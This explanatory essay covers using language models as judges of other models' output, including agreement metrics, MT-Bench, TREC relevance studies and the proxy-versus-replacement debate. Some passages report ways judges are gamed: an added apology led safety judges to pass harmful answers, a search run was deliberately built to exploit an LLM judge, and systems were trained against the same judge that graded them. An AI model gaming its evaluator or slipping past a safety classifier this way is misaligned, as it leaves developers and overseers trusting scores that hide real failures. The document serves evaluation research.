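# Using language models to judge facts and cultural fit: why the scores are a proxy for human evaluation

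## How a language model grades answers, and what agreement with people means

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue text it is given. Chatbots run on LLMs, as do tools that summarise documents, answer customers' questions or write code. Developers need to know how good the output is, but for open-ended tasks they cannot match it against a stored answer, because many different summaries of the same document, for example, may all be acceptable. People can grade such answers, but this takes time and money. Since 2023 developers have increasingly given the job to a second language model. They prompt this model, called an LLM judge, to score, compare or find errors in another system's output. The practice began in machine learning, and Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) note in *LLJ Cards* that it has since reached the social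 sciences.

### What the judge receives and returns

A language model used as a judge receives text and returns text. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes the operation as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the material under evaluation, C is the context around it (mostly instructions), ⊕ joins the two into one prompt, P is the language model, and E is the resulting evaluation. The instructions can be as short as this template from the survey: "Is the sentence supported by the article? Answer 'Yes' or 'No'." Below it, the developer pastes an article and one sentence from a summary of it. The model answers with a single word, which a short script records. After repeating this a few thousand times, the developer can calculate the percentage of sentences that the model judged to be supported.

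Small edits to the template give the other common formats. The developer can ask for a mark from 1 to 5 (scoring) or paste in two summaries and ask which is better (pairwise comparison). Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe the trade-off in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Pairwise comparison picks up finer differences, but the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of systems (ten systems make 45 pairings). Scoring takes fewer judgments when there are many systems, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the developer changes the judge model.

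Either format can also include a reference answer or a rubric. A reference answer is one the developer supplies as the standard for comparison. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), the judge received a quiz question, a list of right answers as the reference, and a model's reply, and returned "correct" or "incorrect". A rubric is a set of written criteria, such as one point for stating the deadline and one for naming the form to fill in.

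Many prompts also ask for a short explanation before the verdict. This helps a developer see where an answer went wrong, but the same process generates the explanation and the verdict, so a fluent explanation doesn't show that the model checked anything. Unless the developer pastes in documents or connects a search tool, the judge can use only the prompt and its parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training.

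### The 2023 study behind the method

Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a test of 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extracting information, reasoning, maths, coding, the sciences and the humanities. Every question had a follow-up. For example, one question was to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up was to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, compared the same pairs.

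Excluding ties, GPT-4 and a human labeller chose the same answer 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two human labellers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 87% of the time. The result, "over 80% agreement, the same as between people", was easy to understand, and the method spread quickly.

The 85% figure excludes ties. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders, because model judges at the time often favoured whichever answer came first, and they counted a verdict that flipped as a tie. Excluding ties left 859 of the 1,343 comparisons on the opening questions. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Guessing would give 33%.

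GPT-4 agreed with the labellers more often (85%) than they agreed with each other (81%), but this doesn't mean it graded better than they did. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, yet a judge that votes A agrees with two people out of three. A judge that tends to side with the majority will therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues also report a fairer comparison, in which the majority verdict matches an individual labeller about 90% of the time, excluding ties. GPT-4 came reasonably close to that ceiling. Its agreement with people was higher on easier pairs, rising from 70% when the two models being compared were similar in strength to nearly 100% when they were far apart.

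The prompt called for a single verdict covering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their study combines these into one number. If one answer was livelier and the other more accurate, the pair still produced one vote. The 85% therefore measures how often GPT-4 shared people's overall preference between two chat answers, not how often it would catch a factual error.

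Zheng and colleagues also tested maths separately, and GPT-4 graded it poorly. They showed it pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. In one example, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. One chatbot answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 worked out the three subtotals correctly but added them up to $295 and judged the second chatbot right. When given the problem without the chatbots' answers, it got $280. Telling GPT-4 to solve each problem before grading cut the failures to 6 of 20, and giving it a solution it had written separately as a reference cut them to 3. The study found a similar weakness on reasoning questions.

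Recent models have largely overcome that weakness on problems with a checkable answer. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on JudgeBench, which has 350 items across maths, coding, analysis and creative writing, labelled for objective correctness. GPT-4o, from 2024, matched the correct label 67% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, matched it 96% of the time. On MT-Bench, the same two models scored 83% and 85%. The gap there is probably so small because the labellers' disagreements with each other leave little room to score above 85%.

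### Qualities inside and outside the text

The template about the article and the sentence includes all the evidence the judge needs. If the developer deletes the article and asks whether the sentence is true, the judge will still return "Yes" or "No" in the same format and at the same speed, but without that evidence.

Some qualities of an answer can be judged from the text alone, such as whether it is fluent, follows the requested format, has a friendly tone, or starts every sentence with A. Other qualities depend on information outside the text. Suppose a tenant asks how much notice a landlord must give, and a chatbot replies clearly and politely with a rule that the legislature repealed last month. The wording doesn't reveal the error, so a language model grading the reply can catch it only if its training data included the change or someone supplies the current law.

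Local meaning works in much the same way. *JuICE* (2026), a collection of cultural errors in chatbot answers, describes a story set in Indonesia in which the scent of jasmine is a pleasant city smell. The grammar is correct and jasmine grows there, but Indonesian readers associate the scent with funerals and ceremonies. In a story set in Bangladesh, the character is in a coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. No reference book lists these as mistakes, and a reader from elsewhere would not notice either one.

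The line between what is visible on the page and what takes interpretation is not perfectly sharp. A reader from the intended audience can see tone on the page, but *JuICE* classes failures of register among the errors that take interpretation. Still, the distinction limits how far a result generalizes. High agreement with people on which chat answer reads better is weak evidence that the judge can spot an answer that relies on a repealed rule.

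### Measuring agreement

A language model judge can have high percentage agreement with people and still be useless. Suppose people grade 100 answers and find 90 acceptable and 10 unacceptable. A judge that passes all 100 agrees with them 90% of the time, even though it identifies none of the unacceptable answers.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much two raters agree beyond what chance would give:

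κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned passes and fails at random, at their usual rates. In the example, people pass 90% of answers and the judge passes 100%. By chance, both would pass an answer 0.9 × 1.0 = 90% of the time and both would fail one 0.1 × 0 = 0% of the time, so pₑ is 0.90. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0. Perfect agreement would give 1.

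Another approach scores the judge separately on good and bad answers. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, here 90 of 90, or 1. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, here 0 of 10, or 0. Discrimination, also known as Youden's J, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 0 here, as it is for any judge that passes good and bad answers at the same rate.

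Precision and recall measure how well a judge identifies one chosen class of answers. Precision is the share of the judge's picks that belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class that the judge picks. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). All three scores depend heavily on which class is chosen. If the class is "acceptable", a judge that accepts all of 100 answers, 90 of which are acceptable, has a precision of 0.90, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95. If the class is "unacceptable", the same judge finds none of the ten unacceptable answers, so its recall and F1 are both 0. Studies of error detection such as *JuICE* treat the errors as the class, which is the harder test.

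A second judge passes 81 of the 90 good answers and fails 9 of the 10 bad ones, so it also agrees with people on 90 of the 100 answers.

| Measure | Judge that passes everything | Judge that errs on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Precision (class: acceptable) | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Recall, or sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| F1 (class: acceptable) | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Specificity | 0 | 0.90 |
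| Discrimination | 0 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |

Agreement cannot separate the two, and F1 slightly prefers the rubber stamp.

Kappa also has a weakness, which Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy*. It depends on the proportion of answers that are bad. The second judge, with sensitivity and specificity both fixed at 0.90, would have a kappa of 0.80 if half the answers were bad, 0.59 if a tenth were, and about 0.14 if one in a hundred were. Collot and colleagues prefer discrimination because it doesn't change with that proportion and is easy to interpret when comparing two systems. If the judge errs at the same rates on both systems, its scores for them will differ on average by the difference in their true pass rates multiplied by the discrimination. A true gap of ten points would show up as eight if the discrimination were 0.80, and would not show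 up at all if it were 0.

Kappa can be lower even when the percentage of agreement is higher. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), two judge models agree with each other on 90.8% of outcomes, but their kappa is only 0.45. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge model agrees with people 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. People in that study agree with each other 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76.

Norman and colleagues report a similar gap on MT-Bench, where their 21 judges reach 79% to 85% agreement but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that seems to explain only part of it. On an evenly balanced two-way choice, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Much of the remaining drop probably comes from ties, which their percentage leaves out and their kappa appears to include.

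A judge can also be close to people answer by answer and still get the total wrong, if its mistakes run in one direction. The rubber stamp reports a pass rate of 100% where the truth is 90%. Thakur and colleagues found a milder version among 13 judges grading quiz answers: most leaned towards "correct" when in doubt, and even the best three gave scores up to five points away from the human ones. (They measured agreement with Scott's pi, a relative of kappa that estimates chance from both raters' pooled verdicts, because of known theoretical problems with kappa.)

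When marks are numerical, researchers often report correlation, which shows whether two sets of marks rise and fall together. A judge that always marks one point lower than people do correlates perfectly with them, even though it never gives the same mark. Of 54 judges in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 correlated with human marks at 0.80 or better, but only 27 of those also passed a comparison with the kappa between human graders, which averaged 0.80.

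If one of these numbers averages over several qualities, agreement on the individual qualities may vary widely. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tests judges on replies to users who show signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three models has an overall kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but the kappa for individual criteria ranges from 0.97 for "No Referral" to 0.34 for "Embellishes". Judging whether a reply embellishes presumably takes more interpretation than checking whether it refers the user to help, which is plain from the text.

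### Ground truth, proxy and three views of the judge

All these calculations treated the human grades as the ground truth, which is the set of verdicts that an evaluation assumes are correct and measures everything else against. The term is too strong, because an evaluation measures a system "with respect to the answer key, not with respect to the universe", as Soboroff (2024) observes in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*.

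A proxy is an easier measurement used in place of the quantity of interest, and it is informative only while the two are correlated. Researchers have mostly defended LLM judges by showing that their scores correlate with human scores. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) call this convergent validity. They argue that it is one of several kinds of validity and is no stronger than the human judgements it relies on.

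Researchers disagree about how much a judge's verdict is worth, and the literature contains three main views. The proxy view is that a judge is useful during development, but human verdicts remain the standard. The substitution view is that a judge can replace human graders if it matches or beats them. Soboroff disagrees with this view, but quotes a team working on a commercial search engine whose model-generated labels proved more accurate than any third-party labeller's. The correction view is that a judge is biased, but a developer can measure its errors on a calibration set, a small sample that people have also graded, and then correct the final score for them.

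## The view that a judge is only a proxy

Some organisations that use LLM judges say that people remain the standard. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compare a model's work with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations. Each comparison takes an expert more than an hour, so Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, also offer a cheaper automated grader, but they "do not consider it a full substitute for industry expert graders". The organisers of WMT25, a machine translation competition, published an early ranking based on two LLM judges and three other automatic metrics. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that human evaluation "is more reliable and will supersede these results".

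Neither group gives a full argument for this position, but other researchers have supplied most of the parts. Put together, they run as follows:

1. No system can score higher than the answer key that an evaluation uses.
2. LLM judges make mistakes, and the systems they grade often make the same ones.
3. Agreement with people on one task does not show that a judge measures the intended quality on another.
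4. A later check can catch a wrong verdict made during development, but a wrong verdict at release reaches users.
5. People are more reliable than the judge in that final check.

Therefore, developers can rely on a judge while they build a system, but people should decide whether it is good enough.

The points about answer keys and agreement are conceptual, so better models would not change them. The other questions are empirical, and their answers could vary between tasks and change as models improve: how often judges err, whether systems share their errors, whether later checks work, and whether people do better.

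### The answer key as a ceiling

Soboroff works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has run TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems, since 1991. The person who invented each search topic reads documents that the competing systems found and marks each one relevant or not. These marks become the answer key. Soboroff objects to letting a language model write it, because "no system can outperform the evaluation's answer key".

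A ranking gets the highest possible score by putting every document marked relevant in the key ahead of all the others. If a system finds a relevant document that is not marked relevant in the key and ranks it near the top, the evaluation counts this as a mistake.

Suppose a judge writes the key for ten yes-or-no questions and gets two of them wrong.

| System | Answers that are really right | Score against the judge's key |
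|---|---|---|
| Perfect system | 10 | 8 |
| Exact copy of the judge | 8 | 10 |
| Repeats the judge's two mistakes and adds one | 7 | 9 |
| Makes one mistake, on a question the judge got right | 9 | 7 |

The perfect system loses two marks for being right where the judge was wrong. The system with three mistakes scores higher because two of its mistakes are also in the judge's answer key. But the system with one mistake, which the judge didn't make, still ranks below the perfect system, as it should.

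So a ceiling doesn't necessarily put systems in the wrong order. If their errors are unrelated to the judge's, the mistakes in the key only shrink the gaps between systems, as low discrimination does, and the better system still scores higher on average. The order may be wrong when a system's errors coincide with the judge's.

Soboroff expects the search systems' errors to coincide with the answer key's, because developers build the systems out of the same language models that would write the key. Soboroff also predicts that each new model will score below the older model that wrote the key, which is hard to avoid because the older model's answers match its own key. But this prediction is less damaging than it sounds, since the new model could still beat every system whose errors are unrelated to the key's.

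GDPval offers some evidence that a judge's agreement with experts depends on how closely it is related to the model it grades. Its grader, which runs on GPT-5, agreed with experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader agreed with experts less often on the output of OpenAI's more capable models. Experts also agree less with each other about strong work, because it is harder to tell apart from a professional's. However, the grader came closest to the experts' own level of agreement on models from other companies, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that models favour their own answers.

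A bad answer key can also harm the best systems most. In 2001 Soboroff and two colleagues replaced TREC's human marks with documents drawn at random from those the systems had found, and the best systems looked like the worst. Other researchers later worked out that this happened because the random key favoured documents that many systems found. Systems therefore scored higher when they resembled each other, and the best systems lost marks for finding relevant documents that the others had missed.

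Soboroff does allow a model to write the key if it has information the systems lack, for example from training on human judgements of the same topics. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) add that a judge can be larger and slower than any practical search system. But they note that if people have to collect the extra information, the evaluation still depends on people, and if software can collect it, a search system could too.

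### Human graders have a ceiling too

The proof holds no matter who wrote the key. Soboroff accepts this, and concludes that the "super-human" scores reported on some benchmarks are measurement error, because a system that was better than the people who wrote the key would lose marks for disagreeing with them. (This does not apply to an exam if the people taking it did not write the answers.) Faggioli and colleagues likewise argue that if human labels are the gold standard, nobody will be able to tell when models have become better than people.

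One defence of human graders is that, for some qualities, people's reactions are what the evaluation is trying to measure. The person who invented a TREC topic knows what they wanted to find. Similarly, if Indonesian readers associate jasmine with funerals, a model that calls it a pleasant city smell is not a better judge than they are. This defence seems right for cultural fit, at least when the graders belong to the intended audience. It doesn't work for facts, because a grader who believes that a repealed rule is still in force is as wrong as a model would be.

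For facts, the proxy view therefore needs evidence that people make fewer mistakes than models, or less harmful ones. Soboroff cites 1998 research by Ellen Voorhees, who found that people often disagree about which documents are relevant, but their disagreements barely change how the systems rank. Faggioli and colleagues add that this holds only if the disagreements have no systematic cause.

LLM judges seem to make systematic errors. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) compared several models with human assessors on two TREC collections and found that the models rated documents too high much more often than too low. Their confidence was almost the same whether they were right or wrong. But the direction of the error may depend on the model and the task. In a small experiment by Faggioli and colleagues in early 2023, GPT-3.5 agreed with assessors on 90% of the irrelevant documents but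 only 47% of the relevant ones, so it was too strict.

A judge that inflated every system's score equally would not change the ranking. The judge's errors support the proxy view only if they favour some systems over others, as they appear to in GDPval. This claim is much more specific than "LLM judges are biased", and researchers have to test it for each judge and each set of systems.

### What agreement with people leaves open

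Chehbouni and colleagues draw on measurement theory, which social scientists use to ask whether a score measures the concept it is named after. They examine four assumptions behind the use of LLM judges: that the judges can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, scale, and are cheap.

Chehbouni and colleagues use SummEval, a popular collection of human ratings of summaries, to show that a correlation between LLM judges' scores and human scores can mean little. The original raters read five summaries at a time and gave each a mark from 1 to 5 for fluency, defined as how well written and grammatical the individual sentences were. Researchers who later tested LLM judges on these ratings changed the task, so the judges and the people were answering different questions, however well their scores correlated. One team wrote its own definition of fluency and used a scale from 1 to 3, while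 another gave no definition and asked for a mark from 1 to 10 or a choice between two summaries.

Correlations between rankings of whole systems have a different weakness. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that adding very good and very bad systems to a comparison raises the correlation, even if the judge cannot separate the top few, which are usually the ones a developer is choosing between. An agreement figure also applies only to the setup that produced it. *Dear Algo* (2026), which describes a search and recommendation system, calls LLM judges "measurement instruments, not task-independent oracles" and treats the model version, prompt, rubric, scale and passing threshold as parts of the instrument. On this account, a developer who changes the prompt needs to validate the judge again.

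Judges mix up criteria, which challenges the assumption that they are capable evaluators. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which models applied their own idea of a criterion despite the instructions, and confused fluency with relevance. A score labelled "fluency" may then partly measure something else, which is a failure of discriminant validity. Chehbouni and colleagues also describe tests of judges that screen chatbot output for safety. Small changes to the output, sometimes just an added apology, led a judge to classify up to 100% of harmful answers as harmless.

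Developers now use LLM judges to train models as well as to grade them. A model trained to score well with an LLM judge will tend to score well with similar judges whether or not it has improved. Kocmi and colleagues note, for example, that some WMT25 participants had used the competition's own LLM judging method as a reward while developing their systems.

Chehbouni and colleagues discuss cost by comparing LLM judges with Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Researchers welcomed it as cheap and scalable, but the quality of its data later declined, and it was criticized for very low pay. Chehbouni and colleagues also worry that LLM judges would displace workers and use a lot of energy. These are reasons to be cautious about using LLM judges widely, but they have little bearing on whether a particular verdict is right.

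The validity argument puts the burden of proof on whoever uses the judge, but it doesn't show that any particular judge is invalid. It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the proxy view, because much of the criticism applies to people as well. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation, which found that researchers often defined their criteria vaguely or not at all. Unsound human scores are a poor basis for release decisions as well as for validating a judge.

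### The cost of a wrong verdict

The case for using judges in development is mostly that they save money and time. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) puts the cost of human evaluation at $1,000 or more per thousand outputs and that of an LLM judge at $10 to $50. If a team tries 50 versions of a chatbot and grades 200 answers from each, human grading would cost at least $10,000, while the judge would cost between $100 and $500. The team could then pay people about $200 to grade the version it wants to release. If the judge was wrong to prefer that version, the human graders may notice before users see it.

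*Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, from the music streaming company Spotify, also describes automated evaluations as proxies. It recommends "quick directional tests for iteration and data gathering, rigorous tests for ship decisions". The company's rigorous test is an experiment that gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of other users. Spotify's teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments because a secondary measure, such as crash rate or session length, has got worse. Earlier evaluations had not flagged those problems.

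This supports the claim that a judge can miss things that matter at release, but it doesn't show that human graders would have caught them. User behaviour is also a proxy for factual accuracy. A tenant who believes a chatbot's wrong answer about notice periods may be satisfied and come back the next day.

Later checks catch bad versions that the judge accepted, but nobody looks again at good versions that it rejected. WMT25 had 36 teams and could not afford to have people evaluate every system, so the organisers used the automatic ranking to choose about 18 systems for each language pair. For the systems left out, the automatic ranking became the official result. If the judges and other metrics had undervalued an unusual but excellent system, the human evaluation would not have corrected the mistake.

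Some teams may also skip the human check and release on the judge's score alone. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a template for documenting decisions in high-stakes fields, makes this easier to spot. It has separate release thresholds for judge scores and human scores, an entry for the gap between the two scores on each quality, and an entry for whether the team applied the human thresholds.

### A compromise from 2023

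Faggioli and colleagues proposed a middle course soon after researchers began using chatbots for this work. They described four ways of dividing the job of judging search results:

| Arrangement | Who does what |
|---|---|
| Human judgment | People judge every document, with at most simple aids such as highlighted search terms |
| AI assistance | People judge, and a model helps, for example by summarising long documents |
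| Human verification | A model proposes a judgment, and people accept or reject it |
| Fully automated | A model judges alone |

The paper also tested full automation, with GPT-3.5 re-judging more than 10,000 passages from TREC's 2021 evaluation at about one cent each. Its kappa with the human assessors was only 0.26, compared with 0.52 between two sets of human judgments in an earlier study. Still, the same system came first under both human and model judgments. The model's judgments were less sensitive, with statistically significant differences between 65% of pairs of systems, compared with 72% for the human judgments. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these results are weak evidence about current judges, but they show how a judge can rank the same system first as people do while disagreeing with them about many individual documents.

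The authors disagreed about how far to go. Their compromise was to have people and a model judge the same documents, compare the labels and the resulting rankings, and only then decide whether the model's judgments were good enough to share. They thought automatic judgments could at least serve for "early prototypes", but most of them did not think full automation was the best path for research. They considered AI assistance the most credible option, but also the least explored. Its success would depend on people remaining independent of the model that helps them, and Soboroff warns that people tend to trust a computer's suggestion more than they should.

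## The view that a judge can replace human graders

Although this debate continues, the team behind Microsoft's Bing has used language models alongside expert labellers for most of its offline evaluation since late 2022, according to Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*.

People who want to replace human graders with a judge only need to show that it does a particular job at least as well as the people a developer could hire. Those people might be crowd workers or specialists, and the job might be ranking dozens of systems or deciding whether one answer is right. A judge that ranks systems as well as crowd workers do may be worse than a specialist at spotting a wrong answer.

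### Cost, consistency and coverage

At the prices Commey gives, the money that buys one human-graded answer buys between 20 and 100 graded by a model. Models also don't get tired, as Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, note, and they can grade every answer instead of a sample. (Consistency only helps so much, since a judge that makes the same mistake every time is perfectly consistent.)

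Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tells developers in its documentation to "prioritize volume over quality", because it considers many questions with slightly noisier automatic grading better than a few that people grade by hand. It describes human grading as the most flexible and high-quality method, but advises developers to avoid it "if possible". It also tells them to test a model's grading for reliability before scaling it up.

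A rough calculation shows why this can be good advice. Suppose one system answers 55% of questions acceptably and another 45%. If people grade 100 answers from each, the expected gap is ten points with a standard error of about seven, so the result could easily be due to chance. A judge with a discrimination of 0.80 reduces the expected gap to eight points, but if it grades 1,000 answers from each system, the standard error falls to about two points and the better system is easy to identify.

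Using a judge to compare two systems only works if the judge errs at the same rates on both. If one system is really eight points worse but the judge gives it ten undeserved points, it comes out two points ahead, and adding more questions makes this wrong result look more certain.

### The UMBRELA study of search results

Upadhyay and colleagues tested replacing human graders entirely at TREC in 2024. Soboroff was a co-author, despite having argued against the practice that same year. Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs. A run is one system's ranked lists of passages for all 301 topics, which came from recent Bing searches such as "why disability insurance is a smart investment".

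For each topic, the organisers pooled the top 20 passages from the runs. They then used a tool called UMBRELA, which imitates Bing's method, to grade every passage from 0 to 3 with GPT-4o. A passage got 0 if it was unrelated to the query, 1 if it was related but answered no part of it, 2 if it contained an answer that was unclear or buried in other material, and 3 if it was devoted to the query and answered it. The model was prompted to consider what the searcher probably wanted, how well the passage matched that, and how trustworthy the passage was.

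TREC's assessors used the same scale, but had time to grade only 27 topics entirely by hand. On another 29 topics they graded only the passages that UMBRELA hadn't rejected, and on 30 more they also saw UMBRELA's grades and could change them.

The study compared the rankings of systems using Kendall's tau. This is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. On the 27 fully manual topics, UMBRELA's rankings compared with the assessors' as follows:

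| Measure of a system's quality | Tau, scores averaged over topics | Average tau within one topic |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 (are the best passages near the top of the first 20?) | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| nDCG@100 (the same for the first 100) | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Recall@100 (how many relevant passages are in the first 100?) | 0.93 | 0.83 |

A tau of 0.89 means that the two rankings put roughly one pair of systems in 18 in opposite orders. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's judgments "can replace fully manual judgments" for measuring how well whole systems perform. Within a single topic, a tau of 0.55 means that the rankings differ on more than one pair in five. Averaging over topics cancels out many of the judge's errors, so a judge can rank systems well overall while being much less reliable on any one topic.

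UMBRELA also graded individual passages more generously than the assessors did. Of the passages it gave the top grade, the assessors agreed on 263 and put 384 one grade lower. One passage described the Roman general Marius through clues, without naming him. UMBRELA identified him and gave the passage the top grade, while the assessor marked it irrelevant. But the assessors were not always right. For a query about cancer rates on "the east coast", one gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European heritage, which UMBRELA had correctly rejected.

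Upadhyay and colleagues also concluded that having people work with the model brought no obvious benefit, because the resulting rankings were no closer to the fully manual ones than UMBRELA's were. This conclusion seems too strong, because they compared UMBRELA's rankings with manual rankings on the same topics, but compared the rankings from people working with the model with manual rankings on different topics. Changing the topics lowers the correlation by itself.

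### Disagreement about the best systems

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reject the study's main conclusion. Both had worked on the 2023 paper by Faggioli and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 reached a tau of 0.86 with the human ranking even though it agreed poorly with humans on individual passages. A tau of 0.89 is not very impressive if a judge that weak can reach 0.86.

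Including very weak systems also raises such correlations. Clarke and Dietz found that tau fell to 0.51 among the 20 systems that people ranked highest, which means UMBRELA and the assessors ordered about 24% of pairs differently. UMBRELA's top system came fifth under the human judgments, and the assessors' top system came sixth under UMBRELA's.

It is unclear how much of this disagreement the judge causes. Any two rankings will differ more on systems of similar quality, and 27 topics is a small sample. No second group of assessors graded the same topics, so nobody knows whether two sets of human judgments would have reached a tau of 0.51 or 0.80 among the top 20. The data therefore don't show whether UMBRELA is as good as another human assessor at picking the best system.

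Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, asked whether researchers would reach the same conclusions about pairs of systems. A researcher normally reports that one system beats another only if the difference is statistically significant, meaning too large to attribute to the choice of topics. Otero and colleagues used TREC data from 2019 to 2023. Each year, people had labelled between 43 and 82 topics, and GPT-4 had labelled between 146 and 618 others.

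GPT-4's labels picked up most of the differences that were significant under the human labels, but they also produced many others. Of the pairs with no significant difference under the human labels, between 54% and 94% had one under GPT-4's, depending on the year and the measure. Some of these extra differences were due to the larger number of topics, which makes a test more sensitive. With equal numbers of topics, the figure was still between 36% and 72%.

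Otero and colleagues call these false positives, which assumes that the human result is correct. With only 43 topics, though, the human evaluation may have missed some real differences. The two sets of labels also covered different topics, so the results for some pairs of systems would have differed even if people had labelled both sets. The true false positive rate is therefore probably lower, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about choosing more labels over better ones. With hundreds of topics labelled by a model, even a small bias in its judgments can look like a significant difference between systems.

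### Systems built with the same judge

A search system can also use a judge to rank its results. It retrieves passages, uses a language model to grade them, and puts those with the highest grades first. The model then does the same task in the system as in the evaluation.

To show the danger of relying on an automatic judge, Clarke's team entered a run in the 2024 competition that it had designed to exploit one. The team pooled the top passages from 15 earlier runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had a model compare the best ones in pairs. The run came fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under the human judgments. The run didn't use UMBRELA's prompt, so keeping that prompt secret would not have prevented the exploit.

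Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everyone did something similar. They reordered every system's results using UMBRELA's grades, and scored the new rankings with both UMBRELA and the human judgments. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 under UMBRELA, but only 0.68 to 0.72 under the human judgments. Among the top five systems, tau was −0.40, which means UMBRELA and the human judgments ordered seven of the ten pairs of systems differently.

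The simulation is an extreme case, because every system used exactly the same grades as the evaluation. Real developers would choose different models and prompts, so the effect would presumably be smaller. But they have a legitimate reason to use a judge's grades in their systems, since the reordering also made most systems better according to people.

*LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (Dietz, 2026) describes a possible spiral. Researchers show that a judge agrees with people on current systems. Developers then build similar judges into new systems, which do improve. The old validation no longer applies to these systems, because their errors overlap with the judge's. The evaluation may then favour inferior systems, which other developers copy.

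Dietz sets four conditions for trusting a judge:

- It is independent of the systems it grades.
- It answers narrow questions that people can inspect, instead of giving one overall grade.
- It relies on material from people that a model could not guess, such as a list of facts that a good answer should include.
- People check it again on current systems in every round of evaluation.

Developers of a judge can meet most of these requirements by design, but the judge's independence depends on what the developers of other systems do. Dietz argues that combining several judges or varying the prompt doesn't solve this for long, because those developers can adopt the same techniques. Human judgment doesn't have this problem because developers can't build it into a system as a reusable component.

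This is an argument rather than an experiment, and we don't yet know how fast judges lose their validity in practice. If it is right, nobody can permanently establish that a judge can replace people. Developers would need some fresh human grades each time, though far fewer than if people graded everything.

### Replacing graders who are not experts

A judge can meet the standard of crowd workers and general staff more easily than that of TREC's trained assessors. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, published by the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested judges on four sets of material that experts had already graded: school essays, answers to specialised biology questions, records of AI agents trying to order DNA online, and chatbots' replies to harmful requests. They compared five ways to set up the judge.

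| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Single rubric | One prompt contains the task, the whole rubric and the answer |
| Metaprompting | A model first rewrites the rubric in more detail |
| List of items | The judge checks one required item at a time, and a script adds up the points |
| Criteria decomposition | A model splits the rubric into smaller criteria, each with its own weight |
| Prompt optimisation | Software searches for the prompt that works best on practice answers written by a model |

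The simplest method, the single rubric, did best overall. Dev and colleagues measured error as the average distance from the experts' grade, as a percentage of the scale. On the replies to harmful requests, GPT-4.1 with a single rubric had an error of 10%, compared with 35% for Prometheus, an older open model trained for grading. On the DNA task its error was 4%, compared with 13% for the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano. The report's headline result, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from these two comparisons, so it shows an improvement over weaker automatic graders, not over people.

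More elaborate methods sometimes made the results much worse. Metaprompting raised the error on harmful requests to at least 44% with every model, which is higher than Prometheus's error. Dev and colleagues suspect that the extra detail added noise and that prompt optimisation fitted the practice answers too closely.

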